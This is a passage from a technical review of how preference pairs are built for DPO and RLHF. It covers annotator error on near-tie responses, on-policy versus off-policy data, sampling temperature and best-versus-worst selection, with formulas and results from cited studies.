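| Pairs used to train the reward model | Correct on the policy's own pairs | Correct on UltraFeedback pairs |
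|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback only | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| The policy's own pairs only | 66.0% | 63.0% |

Both reward models judged the same policy's responses, so the difference between 58.7% and 66.0% must come from the annotator. In the formula, this difference corresponds to halving t. The second reward model still did worse on the policy's own pairs than the first did on UltraFeedback, even though each was tested on the kind of pair it had trained on. Smaller gaps between the policy's own responses would explain this, though one kind of text may also be easier to learn to judge. Better training of the reward model would recover a good part of the fall from 76.2% to 58.7%, which a developer who saw only those two figures might attribute entirely to similar responses.

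### When quality is not normal

The normal curve is a reasonable approximation for some prompts. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) plotted reward scores for 400 responses to each of two prompts and fitted a normal curve to each set, with its own mean and spread. They warn that scores are often skewed or clustered.

Skew increases the share of near ties even if the standard deviation stays the same. Suppose most responses are about equally good and a few are much worse, so quality follows an exponential distribution with a long lower tail. With w = 1 and t = 1, the share of near ties is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39% instead of 28%, and the mislabel rate is 24% instead of 20%. A long upper tail gives the same figures because only the differences in quality between responses matter. With a spread of 0.3, the mislabel rate rises only from 37% to 39%, because most pairs are already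 close.

Sun and colleagues scored ten responses per prompt and found that the average gap between two random responses was similar to the gap between the two middle-ranked responses. Taken literally, this result fits a normal distribution poorly, since normally distributed quality would give an average gap of 1.13w for the random pair and only 0.25w for the middle pair. The scores may have formed clusters, or "similar" may be meant loosely, since both gaps would look small beside the gap between the best and worst of ten, which would average about 3.1w.

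The normal curve fits worst for prompts with one right answer. If a policy answers correctly with probability p, two of its responses tie, meaning both are right or both are wrong, with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is never below one half, and it is 82% when p is 0.9. Pairing the policy that is right 90% of the time with a weaker model that is right 30% of the time lowers the share of ties to 34%. Only the stronger model is right in 63% of pairs, and only the weaker one in the remaining 3%.

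Real prompts vary in difficulty, which adds to the number of ties. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, generated six responses to each of the 541 prompts in IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check. All six responses passed on 218 prompts and all six failed on 54. So on half of the prompts, no pair differed in compliance, even though the responses came from two different language models. Tied responses may still differ in clarity or tone, and annotators who have to choose will choose on those grounds. When one answer is right and the other wrong, the gap is large, and the mislabel rate depends mainly on whether the annotator can spot the mistake.

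### When spread and error are not constant

The calculation so far uses the same spread for every prompt. Suppose instead that half of the prompts have a spread of 0.3 and half have a spread of 1.38, which leaves the average variance at 1. Near ties then make up 48% of pairs instead of 28%, and the mislabel rate is 26% instead of 20%. The prompts with a narrow spread add more wrong labels than those with a wide spread remove. A developer who measures one average spread for a whole dataset therefore tends to underestimate the number of near ties.

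Human ratings suggest that responses differ more in quality on some prompts than on others. In HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset from 2023, annotators rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that all four responses received the same rating on 57 of 378 prompts, or 15%. Because there were only five possible ratings, some of the responses that received the same rating must still differ in helpfulness.

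The annotator's error can also depend on length or style. Suppose an annotator likes long answers and length is unrelated to quality. When both responses come from one policy, the difference in length varies from pair to pair, so the preference acts like extra random error. If the extra error and the ordinary error each have a standard deviation of 1, the total error has a standard deviation of √2, and the mislabel rate for a spread of 1 rises from 20% to 25%. Asking more annotators with the same taste would not remove the extra error.

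An annotator's preference for one style can do more damage when the responses come from two models, because the difference in style then favors the same model in most pairs. In the two-model case above, if the weaker model's style adds 1 to the quality that the annotator perceives, the mislabel rate rises from 9% to 21%. Two responses from one policy usually share a style, so much of this bias cancels. A calculation based on the quality gap alone does not include this advantage of same-source pairs.

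### Spreads measured within a prompt

Published measurements mostly use scores from reward models or AI judges, and their scales are arbitrary. The ratio of error to spread is more useful, and researchers can estimate it by judging the same responses more than once. If two independent judgings put a pair in the same order with probability a, the normal model gives

cos(π(1 − a)) = 2w² / (2w² + t²)

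and the mislabel rate follows from the ratio t/w.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) provide suitable figures for three sets of prompts in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked each response against a list of criteria written for that prompt, and the response earned points for each criterion it met. The researchers compared responses from the same policy and repeated the judging. The last column below shows the formula applied to their results, assuming that their agreement figures compare two judgings at a time.

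| Prompts | Pairs with equal scores | Other pairs that kept their order | Mislabel rate from the normal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 2.5% | 77.5% | 16% |
| Science | 13.3% | 70.6% | 22% |
| Rubrics as Rewards Science | 60.2% | 63.8% | 28% |

GPT-5.5 was consistent on individual criteria, giving the same verdict about 95% of the time in all three sets. The order of two responses was much less stable because few criteria separated them, and when two responses differ on only one or two criteria, a single changed verdict can reverse their order. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, all the responses in a group received the same verdict on 61% of the criteria for medical prompts, 69% for science prompts and 81% for the third set. The differences between the three sets therefore seem to come from how much the responses varied, since the judge's consistency hardly changed.

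The estimated mislabel rates are probably too low, because repeated judging does not expose mistakes that GPT-5.5 makes every time.

For human annotators, the mislabel rate can be estimated from the reliability of their ratings, which is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put reliability in HelpSteer2 at 0.48 for a single rater and 0.73 for the average of three. Average ratings in that dataset hardly differ from prompt to prompt, so nearly all of the real variance lies between responses to the same prompt. If one annotator rates both responses independently and the higher rating decides the label, the mislabel rate is arccos(√reliability) / π, or 26% for one rater and 17% for the average of three. Two other ways of computing a single rater's reliability gave 0.62 and 0.78, which would lower the single-rater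 mislabel rate to 21% or 16%.

The model predicts that 40% of pairs are near ties if reliability is 0.48, and 21% if it is 0.78. When annotators compared HelpSteer2 responses directly, they called 1,911 of 8,677 training pairs (22%) ties. That share is of the same order as the predictions, although an annotator's idea of a tie may not match a cutoff of t/2. HelpSteer2 also mixes responses from several models, so sampling from a single policy would probably produce more near ties.

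The measured spread of scores depends heavily on the scorer. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* rescaled each reward model's scores to a standard deviation of about 1 over all prompts together. On that scale, ArmoRM's reference scores had an average within-prompt variance of 0.256, equivalent to a spread of 0.51. The five reward models trained for the experiment gave spreads between 0.56 and 0.79 for the same policy. A scorer's random errors make responses look more varied than they are, so a wide measured spread does not guarantee large differences in quality.

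A scorer can also miss differences between responses. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines groups of four responses from late in training. One judge gave nearly constant scores within every group sampled, while two others still gave the responses different scores. Each judge had trained its own policy, so the judges were scoring different responses, but a judge that scores everything near the top of its scale leaves little room for a gap.

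The reference variance of 0.256 also means that about three quarters of the variation in scores lay between prompts. Ordinary response pairs cannot use this variation because both responses answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues therefore propose comparing responses to different prompts, and prove that the average gap is at least as large as in same-prompt pairs if quality is normally distributed. At the reference variance, the typical gap would roughly double. The annotator would then have to decide whether, say, an explanation of autumn leaves is better than a piece of code, and the larger gap helps only if this comparison does not increase the annotator's error by as much.

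## Drawing both responses from the model being trained

When a model trains on pairs of its own responses, the better kinds of response become more likely and the worse kinds less likely, so pairs from later rounds may contain fewer clear mistakes for an annotator to notice. The developer then pays the same amount for less reliable labels. Many developers accept this because they expect a model to learn more from labels on its own current responses than from labels on other models' responses.

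### Human ratings during the training of Llama 2

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, using newer versions of the model to write the responses as training went on. Over the batches, the share of pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply, and the share they rated "significantly better" fell. The last three batches contain 45% of all the comparisons, so close comparisons from late in training make up a large part of the dataset.

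Touvron and colleagues attribute the change to better models, which left annotators choosing between two equally good responses. This explanation is incomplete because, under the normal model of quality, the gap between two responses depends on the spread of quality, not the average. A better model therefore produces closer pairs only if its responses also vary less, for instance because training has removed its worst responses but barely improved its best ones.

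To make the pairs more diverse, Meta drew the two responses from different variants of the model and varied the temperature. Drawing both from a single variant at one temperature would probably have produced more near ties. But if the early variants differed more from each other than the later ones did, annotators would have seen fewer wide gaps in quality over time, even if the spread in quality within each variant had stayed the same.

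The annotators' task changed over the same period. Meta asked them to start with simple prompts and move on to more complex ones. The average response grew from 159 to 259 tokens, and the average example, including the earlier conversation, grew from 547 to 1,008, while the number of turns stayed at about four. Longer texts take more effort to compare, which would increase the annotators' error. Meta also kept adding annotators, and newcomers may have been more willing to say they were unsure. Harder prompts could have had the opposite effect, because a model that makes more mistakes gives annotators more mistakes to notice. The ratings are good evidence that comparisons became harder to judge as training went on, but we cannot determine from them how much of the change came from smaller quality gaps.

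### Similar responses and shrinking score gaps

*AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared pairs written by Mistral-7B-Instruct with pairs from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models. The preferred and rejected responses were more alike in Mistral's own pairs, with a sentence similarity score of 0.86, compared with 0.64 in UltraFeedback. Mistral also assigned about the same probability to both of its own responses, with a typical value of 76% per token. For UltraFeedback, the typical value was 32% for preferred responses and 15% for rejected ones.

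Shen and colleagues infer that such similar responses will be hard for a reward model to rank. This is plausible, although similar wording does not guarantee a small quality gap. They built their training pairs from the responses that PairRM, a small public reward model, ranked best and worst, so two random responses from the same model may well be even more alike.

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed such pairs over several rounds of self-rewarding training, in which a model writes several responses to each prompt, scores them itself, and trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The researchers trained Llama3.1-8B this way and had a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, score the pairs. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank to a ninth of its original size. The trained model's internal representations of the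 two responses (the numbers it computes for each one) also became more alike.

The ninefold drop may overstate how much the responses converged. The model chose the best and worst responses by its own scores, so the gap that GPT-4o-mini measured would also have shrunk if the model had become a worse judge. If the model had picked at random, the average gap would have been zero no matter how much the responses varied. The growing similarity of the representations suggests that the responses did converge, but it doesn't show how much closer they became in quality.

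Wang and colleagues argue that convergence eventually stops DPO from learning. The DPO gradient for a pair is the product of a weight, which is always below 1, and a difference between two gradients, one for the log-probability of each response. They prove that the size of this difference is at most

C · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the representations of the preferred and rejected responses and C is a finite number that depends on the pair. As the representations approach each other, the two gradients cancel and the update vanishes, provided that C does not grow as fast as the distance shrinks.

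This argument covers responses with similar representations, but two answers of similar quality can take quite different approaches. Their gradients then differ, so DPO makes a substantial update in a direction that depends on a nearly random label. Shen and colleagues worry that DPO updates too strongly on similar pairs, because it pushes two likely responses apart however little they differ. They suspect that this contributes to responses growing longer in iterative DPO. The same dataset can waste labels on nearly identical texts and also contain noisy labels for differently worded responses of nearly equal quality.

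The two teams also propose different remedies. Shen and colleagues change the loss so that, at the start of training, a pair counts for more if the reference model already gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, and for less if it does not. This reduces the influence of labels that conflict with the reference model, many of which may be wrong. It also slows the correction of the model's own errors, because a correct label gets less weight when the reference model favours the bad answer.

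Wang and colleagues change the pairs instead. Each round of their method has five steps:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven responses to a prompt, and the current model scores all of them.
2. The current model's best response becomes the preferred one, and the lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO trains a temporary model on these pairs.
4. The temporary model writes seven more responses, and the best of them replaces the preferred response if it scores higher.
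5. DPO trains the current model on the improved pairs.

Two rounds of this method use about as much computing as four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. With Llama3.1-8B, it won 29.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 19.7% for the ordinary method. Many of the new pairs are off-policy, because the rejected response can come from the initial model and the preferred one from a model that is a step ahead. The method also selects from more responses, which by itself widens the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the use of older and newer models contributed.

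### Label accuracy across rounds

A shrinking gap should make labels less accurate in later rounds. Long, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*. They trained a model to coach a simulated client on health. At selected points in the conversation, the coach wrote several replies, and GPT-5.4-mini scored them on three coaching skills. The researchers took the 20 pairs with the widest score margins from each of four rounds and asked a trained practitioner to choose the better reply without seeing the scores.

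The practitioner agreed with the AI judge on 18 of the 20 pairs from round 3, 16 from round 6, 13 from round 9 and 15 from round 12. Long and colleagues suggest that in early rounds one reply often contained a clear mistake, such as unsolicited advice, while later replies differed only in timing and phrasing. The drop is in the expected direction, but a difference as large as 18 versus 13 would arise by chance about one time in eight even if the true rates were equal. The judge's totals also took later turns of the conversation into account, while the practitioner saw only the two replies and what came before them, so some of the disagreement may have nothing to do with near ties. Agreement on ordinary pairs was probably lower, since the pairs tested here were the ones the judge had found easiest to separate.

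Wrong labels can do more damage when training continues for several rounds, because each round starts from a model that the previous labels shaped. *TPMM-DPO* includes a test in which the researchers added different amounts of noise to the labels in three rounds of iterative DPO:

| Label noise | Score after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
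| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

Without added noise, every round improved the model. With 10% noise, the third round undid part of the gain from the second, and with 30% noise it undid nearly all of it. Under the normal model, 20% to 37% of same-source pairs are mislabeled in the cases worked out above, but those rates can't be matched directly to rows of this table. Added noise affects obvious and close pairs alike, while an annotator's mistakes fall mostly on near ties, where choosing the slightly worse response should do less harm. Every row, including the one without added noise, also contains the reward model's mistakes.

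### Why developers still label a model's own responses

One argument for on-policy pairs is that the labels apply to text the model produces. DPO adjusts the probabilities of the responses in its dataset, but users see whatever the model writes after training. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes this as a distribution shift, in which the policy learns from one distribution of text but generates from its own, where what it learned may not apply well. The token probabilities that Shen and colleagues measured suggest that this shift can be large. Mistral would rarely write the responses in UltraFeedback, so a label on one of them affects its usual answers only indirectly.

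A model may learn more per comparison from on-policy labels, but it can also learn indirectly from responses it would never have written, because it uses the same parameters for all the text it processes. Touvron and colleagues kept public datasets of other models' responses in the training data for Meta's reward models after finding that these datasets did no harm.

*TELLER* (2026) points out that a fixed dataset contains the errors the model made when it wrote the responses, and training may since have removed them. If the model no longer blames frost for red leaves, another pair that penalizes this mistake teaches it little. New responses contain the mistakes it still makes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, also argues that a fixed dataset can hide errors in how the current model ranks responses, and that data sampled from that model exposes them.

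But an on-policy pair can correct a mistake only if one response contains it and the other does not. If the model makes the mistake in a share q of its responses, the probability that exactly one of two independent responses contains it is 2q(1 − q). This is 50% when q is 50%, 18% when q is 90%, and only 2% when q is 99%. On-policy pairs are therefore much better at correcting occasional mistakes than those the model nearly always makes. The survey likewise says that a model cannot learn good behaviour from its own responses if it hardly ever produces it. The formula is symmetric, so pairs also become uninformative about a mistake once training has almost removed it, and some of the increase in near ties results from this success.

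Developers also collect new pairs to keep the reward model accurate. Touvron and colleagues warn that its accuracy can fall quickly when the policy starts to produce unfamiliar kinds of text, so Meta gathered new human labels on the latest models before each round of training. The Pythia experiment described earlier supports this, since the reward model trained on the policy's own pairs was more accurate on such pairs than the one trained on UltraFeedback. This benefit depends on new labels. In the usual form of iterative DPO, the reward model stays fixed after the first round and scores responses that are increasingly different from its training data.

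Label quality matters even when the responses are new in every round. Zhang and colleagues, who compared iterative with ordinary DPO, ran the same iterative procedure with two sources of labels. The final model won 72.7% of comparisons when the labels came from a separate preference model and 66.8% when they came from the policy's own implicit rewards.

### Experiments with online and offline data

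Online training uses new responses from the policy as it changes, while offline training does not. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, summarizes a 2024 study in which Yunhao Tang and colleagues trained policies both ways with Identity Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO. The online policies won more comparisons. The offline policies were better at identifying the preferred response in a pair but worse at writing responses. Neither larger models nor other loss functions closed the gap.

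Shen and colleagues found a similar advantage when they varied only the responses. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, using either the model's own responses or UltraFeedback's, and ranked both sets with PairRM. Training on the model's own responses gave a win rate of 25.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 16.4% for UltraFeedback's. But it also made the model's answers 35% longer, and AI judges tend to favour long answers. Correcting for length changed the win rates to 23.7% and 20.8%, which removed about two thirds of the apparent advantage.

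In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) varied the sources of the preferred and rejected responses separately. They trained two sizes of Baichuan2, a Chinese and English model, on mathematics problems. For the on-policy responses, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 chose the best and the worst after being shown the correct solution. The off-policy preferred responses were the dataset's own solutions, and the off-policy rejected responses came from Qwen1.5-7B, an older and weaker model. The last two columns below give the share of test answers that GPT-4 awarded full marks.

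| Preferred response | Rejected response | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | No preference training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Own | Own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Dataset | Own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Own | Qwen1.5-7B | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Dataset | Qwen1.5-7B | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Fully on-policy pairs gave the best result for both models, but they beat fully off-policy pairs by 10 points for the smaller model and by less than one for the larger. The labels may explain some of the difference. GPT-4 compared the on-policy solutions with each other, while the off-policy pairs were labelled by source, even though Qwen1.5-7B must have solved some of the problems correctly.

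Yan and colleagues offer an explanation unrelated to label accuracy. DPO tends to reduce the probability of a rejected response much faster than it changes the probability of the preferred one. Once the rejected response is extremely unlikely, further training can shift probability to unchecked responses outside the dataset. A rejected response sampled from the policy itself starts out more likely, so it takes longer to become that unlikely. In their experiments, the probability of rejected responses fell most slowly with fully on-policy pairs.

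*Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) also reports that online methods and online-offline hybrids clearly outperformed offline methods for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It adds that the quality and diversity of the model's own responses often limit these methods, and that its own method does better by combining those responses with existing data.

### Models that learn more from other models' responses

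Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that the advantage of on-policy pairs can reverse. They trained three models for two rounds and tried every order of on-policy and off-policy data. The off-policy pairs were UltraFeedback responses, and PairRM labelled all pairs. The table gives each model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
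|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

In the first round, on-policy pairs improved Llama-3 three times as much as off-policy pairs did, but they improved Zephyr less than half as much and made Phi-2 worse. Zephyr reached its best result, 33.3%, with off-policy pairs followed by on-policy pairs, but only 19.2% with two on-policy rounds. Off-policy pairs also worked better for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, although neither model's length-corrected win rate reached 10%.

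Sun, Li and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model rarely produces good responses and needs varied examples to learn what annotators like. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it already writes fairly well and gains more from high-quality responses close to its own. To identify a model's stage, they use the preference model to compare two of its responses to each prompt with two off-policy responses, in all four combinations. If the model's responses win more than half of these comparisons, it is in the second stage and should train on its own responses.

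Before training, Llama-3 won 62% of the comparisons, Zephyr 40% and Phi-2 23%, and these shares correctly predicted which data would be better for each model. After a round of off-policy training, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, and on-policy pairs became the better choice. The test failed once, when Zephyr won 58% of the comparisons after a round of on-policy training but still gained more from off-policy pairs (8.5 points, against 5.5). The boundary between the two stages also depends on the alternative data, so a model could be in the first stage relative to one dataset and in the second relative to another.

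A further experiment helps separate the effect of on-policy sampling from the effect of drawing both responses from one model. The researchers trained Zephyr on pairs in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written both responses, which were of higher quality than the UltraFeedback responses but less diverse. Training on these pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points in the first round, compared with 5.6 points for Zephyr's own pairs and 12.7 for UltraFeedback. Drawing both responses from one model, whichever model it was, seems to have limited Zephyr's gains at this stage. Near ties could be the reason, since responses from several models should differ more in quality. But UltraFeedback also exposed Zephyr to more kinds of answer, and the researchers did not measure label accuracy in this experiment.

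In the second round, after Zephyr had trained on UltraFeedback, its own pairs added 12.5 points to its length-corrected win rate and Llama-3's pairs added 8.6. Without the length correction, the two final models had nearly the same win rate, 36.9% and 37.0%. On-policy data therefore appears to add a benefit beyond that of good same-source data only when win rates are corrected for length.

### Whether on-policy pairs have to be near ties

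On-policy responses all come from the model being trained, but they can differ a little or a lot. Two draws from one policy are often close because they share a prompt, a model and a setting. RLCD, a method for building contrast pairs, is motivated by the claim that such responses are too alike to label reliably. But the share of near ties depends on how much the policy's responses vary relative to the annotator's error. For example, a policy that solves a problem half of the time produces one right and one wrong answer in half of its pairs.

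Yan and colleagues avoided most near ties without using another model by pairing the best and worst of eight solutions and dropping problems on which the eight were all good or all bad. Their results are therefore good evidence for on-policy pairs with a clear winner, but little evidence about what a model learns from two random responses. In *TELLER*, the model matches entries in a table with the right records in a database. Each round pairs the correct record with a wrong one that the current model chose, so only the mistakes are on-policy. These pairs are off-policy under the strict definition, but they target the model's current errors and have an obvious winner.

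New prompts can also widen the gap. In the health-coaching experiment, Long and colleagues trained the simulated client to say things that the current coach handled badly. On a five-point scale, the coach's average score against a difficult test client rose from 2.80 after the first round to 4.25 after the twelfth. When the client stayed fixed during training, the coach reached only 3.10. According to the researchers, that coach had learned to handle whatever the fixed client said, so its alternative replies all scored well and few pairs had a clear winner. The test client came from the version of the experiment with the trained client, which gave that version's coach an advantage. Still, the result suggests that a policy's replies can seem similar in quality on familiar prompts and vary widely on harder ones.

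Unselected on-policy pairs can be useful too, despite the near ties among them. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) drew two responses at temperature 1.0 from a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B for each of 10,000 instructions and paid people to label the pairs. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on these labels raised the model's human-judged win rate against an older OpenAI model from 44% to 55%. The researchers also trained on labels from a simulated group of 13 AI annotators, with a quarter of the labels reversed at random to imitate human inconsistency. The resulting win rate was 43%, no better than before, while labels from a single, more consistent GPT-4 annotator raised it to 50%.

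## Widening the gap with temperature and selection from many samples

A single policy can supply pairs with a clear winner if its responses vary enough in quality. Developers can increase the variation by raising the sampling temperature, or they can draw many responses and pair two that a scorer ranks far apart. Both methods keep the pairs on-policy.

### How temperature changes the average and the spread

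A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be sampled, so responses differ more from one another. They usually vary more in quality too, although two differently worded answers can be equally good. Average quality eventually falls as the temperature rises, because a few badly chosen tokens can spoil an answer.

Within the range of temperatures that developers normally use, the average reward often falls only slightly as temperature rises. In tests of *MATO* (2026), a method that tailors responses to a user's preferences as the model writes, it fell from 0.331 at temperature 0 to 0.298 at temperature 1. The decline is not always steady. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that rewards peaked at 0.7 and were considerably lower at 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. At higher temperatures the decline can be steep, as Kong and Lin found for a Llama model at 1.5.

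In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured both the average and the gap. Gemma-2-9B wrote five responses to each prompt, each continuing from a few tokens written by a stronger model. The researchers then paired the responses that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest.

| Temperature | Average reward | Gap between best and worst | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1498 | 0.0148 | 70.9% |
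| 0.6 | 0.1498 | 0.0153 | 71.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.1498 | 0.0157 | 72.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.1497 | 0.0162 | 70.6% |

The gap widened by 9% between temperatures of 0.5 and 0.8, while the average hardly moved. Under the normal model, a spread 9% wider would lower the mislabel rate of random pairs only from 20% to 18%, so raising the temperature does little to reduce mislabeling in this range. The win rate peaked at 0.7. Wang and colleagues think responses were too alike at 0.5 and too far from what the policy would normally write at 0.8. But the four win rates lie within two points of each other on a benchmark of 805 prompts, so the peak could be due to chance.

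*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) also describes a useful middle range of temperatures. Below a threshold that differed between models, repeated responses were mostly identical and could not form pairs. Among temperatures above about 0.9, Gemma-2-2B learned more at the lower ones, where the rejected response was harder to tell from the preferred one. The temperature that produces the widest gap between responses may therefore not be the best for training.

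When answers are either right or wrong, the effect of temperature depends on the question. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, used four models and typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 or more temperatures. For almost every question, the probability p of a correct answer had a single peak across temperatures. For some questions, p was 1 at temperature 0 and fell as the temperature rose, while for others it started at 0, rose up to some temperature and then fell.

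Two answers to a question are most likely to form a clear pair, with one right and one wrong, when the model answers correctly half the time. If the model always gets a question right at temperature 0, raising the temperature produces more clear pairs until half of the answers are wrong. If a question is so hard that the model never gets half of its answers right at any temperature, the temperature with the most correct answers also gives the most clear pairs, so no single temperature is best for both kinds of question.

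Preference training also changes which temperature works best. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), a model trained by reinforcement learning needed a temperature of 0.9 on one set of mathematics problems to match the randomness of its base model at 0.6. The trained model also stayed fairly stable at temperatures above 1.0, where the base model's performance dropped. A developer who keeps one temperature through several rounds of training may see the responses become more alike, and could raise the temperature with less harm to performance than before.

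### Pairing a low-temperature response with a high-temperature one

Drawing one response at a low temperature and the other at a high one can make a clear winner more likely, depending on how far the higher temperature lowers average quality. Suppose that quality has a spread of 1 at the high temperature and 0.5 at the low one, and that the annotator's error t is 1, as in the earlier cases.

| Pair | Near ties | Mislabel rate |
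|---|---|---|
| Both at the low temperature | 52% | 30% |
| Both at the high temperature | 28% | 20% |
| One of each, equal averages | 35% | 23% |
| One of each, high-temperature average lower by 1 | 24% | 18% |

If high- and low-temperature responses have the same average quality, a mixed pair produces more near ties than two high-temperature draws, because the difference in quality has a variance of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 instead of 2. The high-temperature average has to be about 0.77 lower before the mixed pair produces as few near ties. The figures from *InCo-DPO* suggest that ordinary temperature settings lower the average by much less, so a developer would need a temperature high enough to damage many responses.

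Such damage would also change what the policy learns from the labels. When the averages differ by 1, the low-temperature response is better in 81% of pairs, so the policy can fit most labels by making its likely tokens even likelier. A developer can get much the same effect without training by lowering the temperature at deployment. When both responses are sampled at the same high temperature, temperature gives neither an advantage, and the label depends more on what the responses contain.

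### Pairing the best response with the worst

Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of n responses, as is common in iterative DPO, can widen the gap much more than temperature usually does. To train a Cantonese reasoning model, *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) sampled four responses per prompt at temperature 0.7, two of them with an instruction to be extremely detailed. It used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge and dropped pairs whose composite scores differed by less than 1.0.

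If quality is normally distributed with spread w and the scorer makes no mistakes, the average gap between the best and worst of n responses is d(n) · w, where d(n) is 1.13 for n = 2, 2.33 for n = 5 and 3.08 for n = 10. The average gap between the best and worst of five responses is therefore about twice that of a random pair. The gap grows slowly after that, and d(n) is only about 5.0 for n = 100.

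A real scorer makes mistakes, and selection favours responses that it has misjudged. The top-scoring response is partly good and partly lucky, while the bottom one is partly bad and partly unlucky. Suppose that each score is the true quality plus an independent normal error with standard deviation v. Scores then have a standard deviation of √(w² + v²), and the average score gap is d(n) times that. On average, only a fraction w² / (w² + v²) of a score difference reflects a difference in quality, so

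real gap = d(n) · w² / √(w² + v²)

When v equals w, this is d(n) · w / √2. For n = 5, the real gap is 1.64w instead of 2.33w.

| Responses drawn | Real gap, perfect scorer | Real gap, scorer with v = w | Gap in that scorer's scores | Wrong labels from that scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13w | 0.80w | 1.60w | 25% |
| 5 | 2.33w | 1.64w | 3.29w | about 8% |
| 10 | 3.08w | 2.18w | 4.35w | about 3% |

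In every row, the gap in scores is twice the real gap in quality, so a developer who treats the scores as quality will overestimate the gap. Selection with this poor scorer still greatly reduces the share of near ties. With w = 1 and t = 1, near ties make up about 13% of best-against-worst pairs from five responses, compared with 28% of random pairs. The 13% is close to the 11% found earlier for two models whose averages are 2 apart.

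The temperature that produces the best top response rises with the number of responses. If the average quality is m, the best of n responses has an expected quality of m + d(n) · w / 2. Suppose a higher temperature lowers the average by 0.3 and raises the spread w from 1 to 1.2. The best of five then gets worse by 0.07, but the best of 100 improves by 0.20, while the gap between best and worst grows by 20% in both cases. Touvron and colleagues found that the highest rewards among 10 to 100 responses from a trained Llama 2 chat model came at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3. They also had to readjust the temperature as training progressed.

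### Biases that selection amplifies

The calculation assumes that the scorer's errors are random. If the scorer consistently overrates long answers, the highest- and lowest-scoring of many responses will also tend to be a long one and a short one, and the policy will learn to write longer ones. *CantoneseLLM v2* deliberately imposed such a difference by requiring the preferred response to have the longer final answer. Drawing more responses makes an unintended bias worse, because the sample is more likely to include a response with the feature the scorer overrates.

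*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) derives a similar limit in a simplified mathematical model, where an imperfect reward guides the choice among 50 responses. A strict preference for high rewards can amplify the mismatch between the reward and true quality, and a nearly random choice wastes the information in the reward. The error was lowest somewhere in between. *Ada-RS* (2026) applies a softer rule to pairs, using the probability

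exp((Δ − Δmax) / β)

where Δ is the pair's reward gap, Δmax is the widest gap available for that prompt, and β sets how strict the selection is. A pair whose gap is smaller than the widest by β has a 37% chance of staying in the data. This keeps some variety among the pairs, at the price of more close ones.

A better scorer helps more directly. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran iterative DPO on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma with two scorers, a separate reward model and the implicit rewards from DPO. Ordinary DPO had given the model a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9% with the reward model but only to 11.1% with the implicit rewards. On unfamiliar prompts or responses, the implicit rewards were on average 3 percentage points less accurate than the reward model,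 so a modest loss of accuracy may have removed much of the benefit of new pairs.

### How bad the rejected response should be

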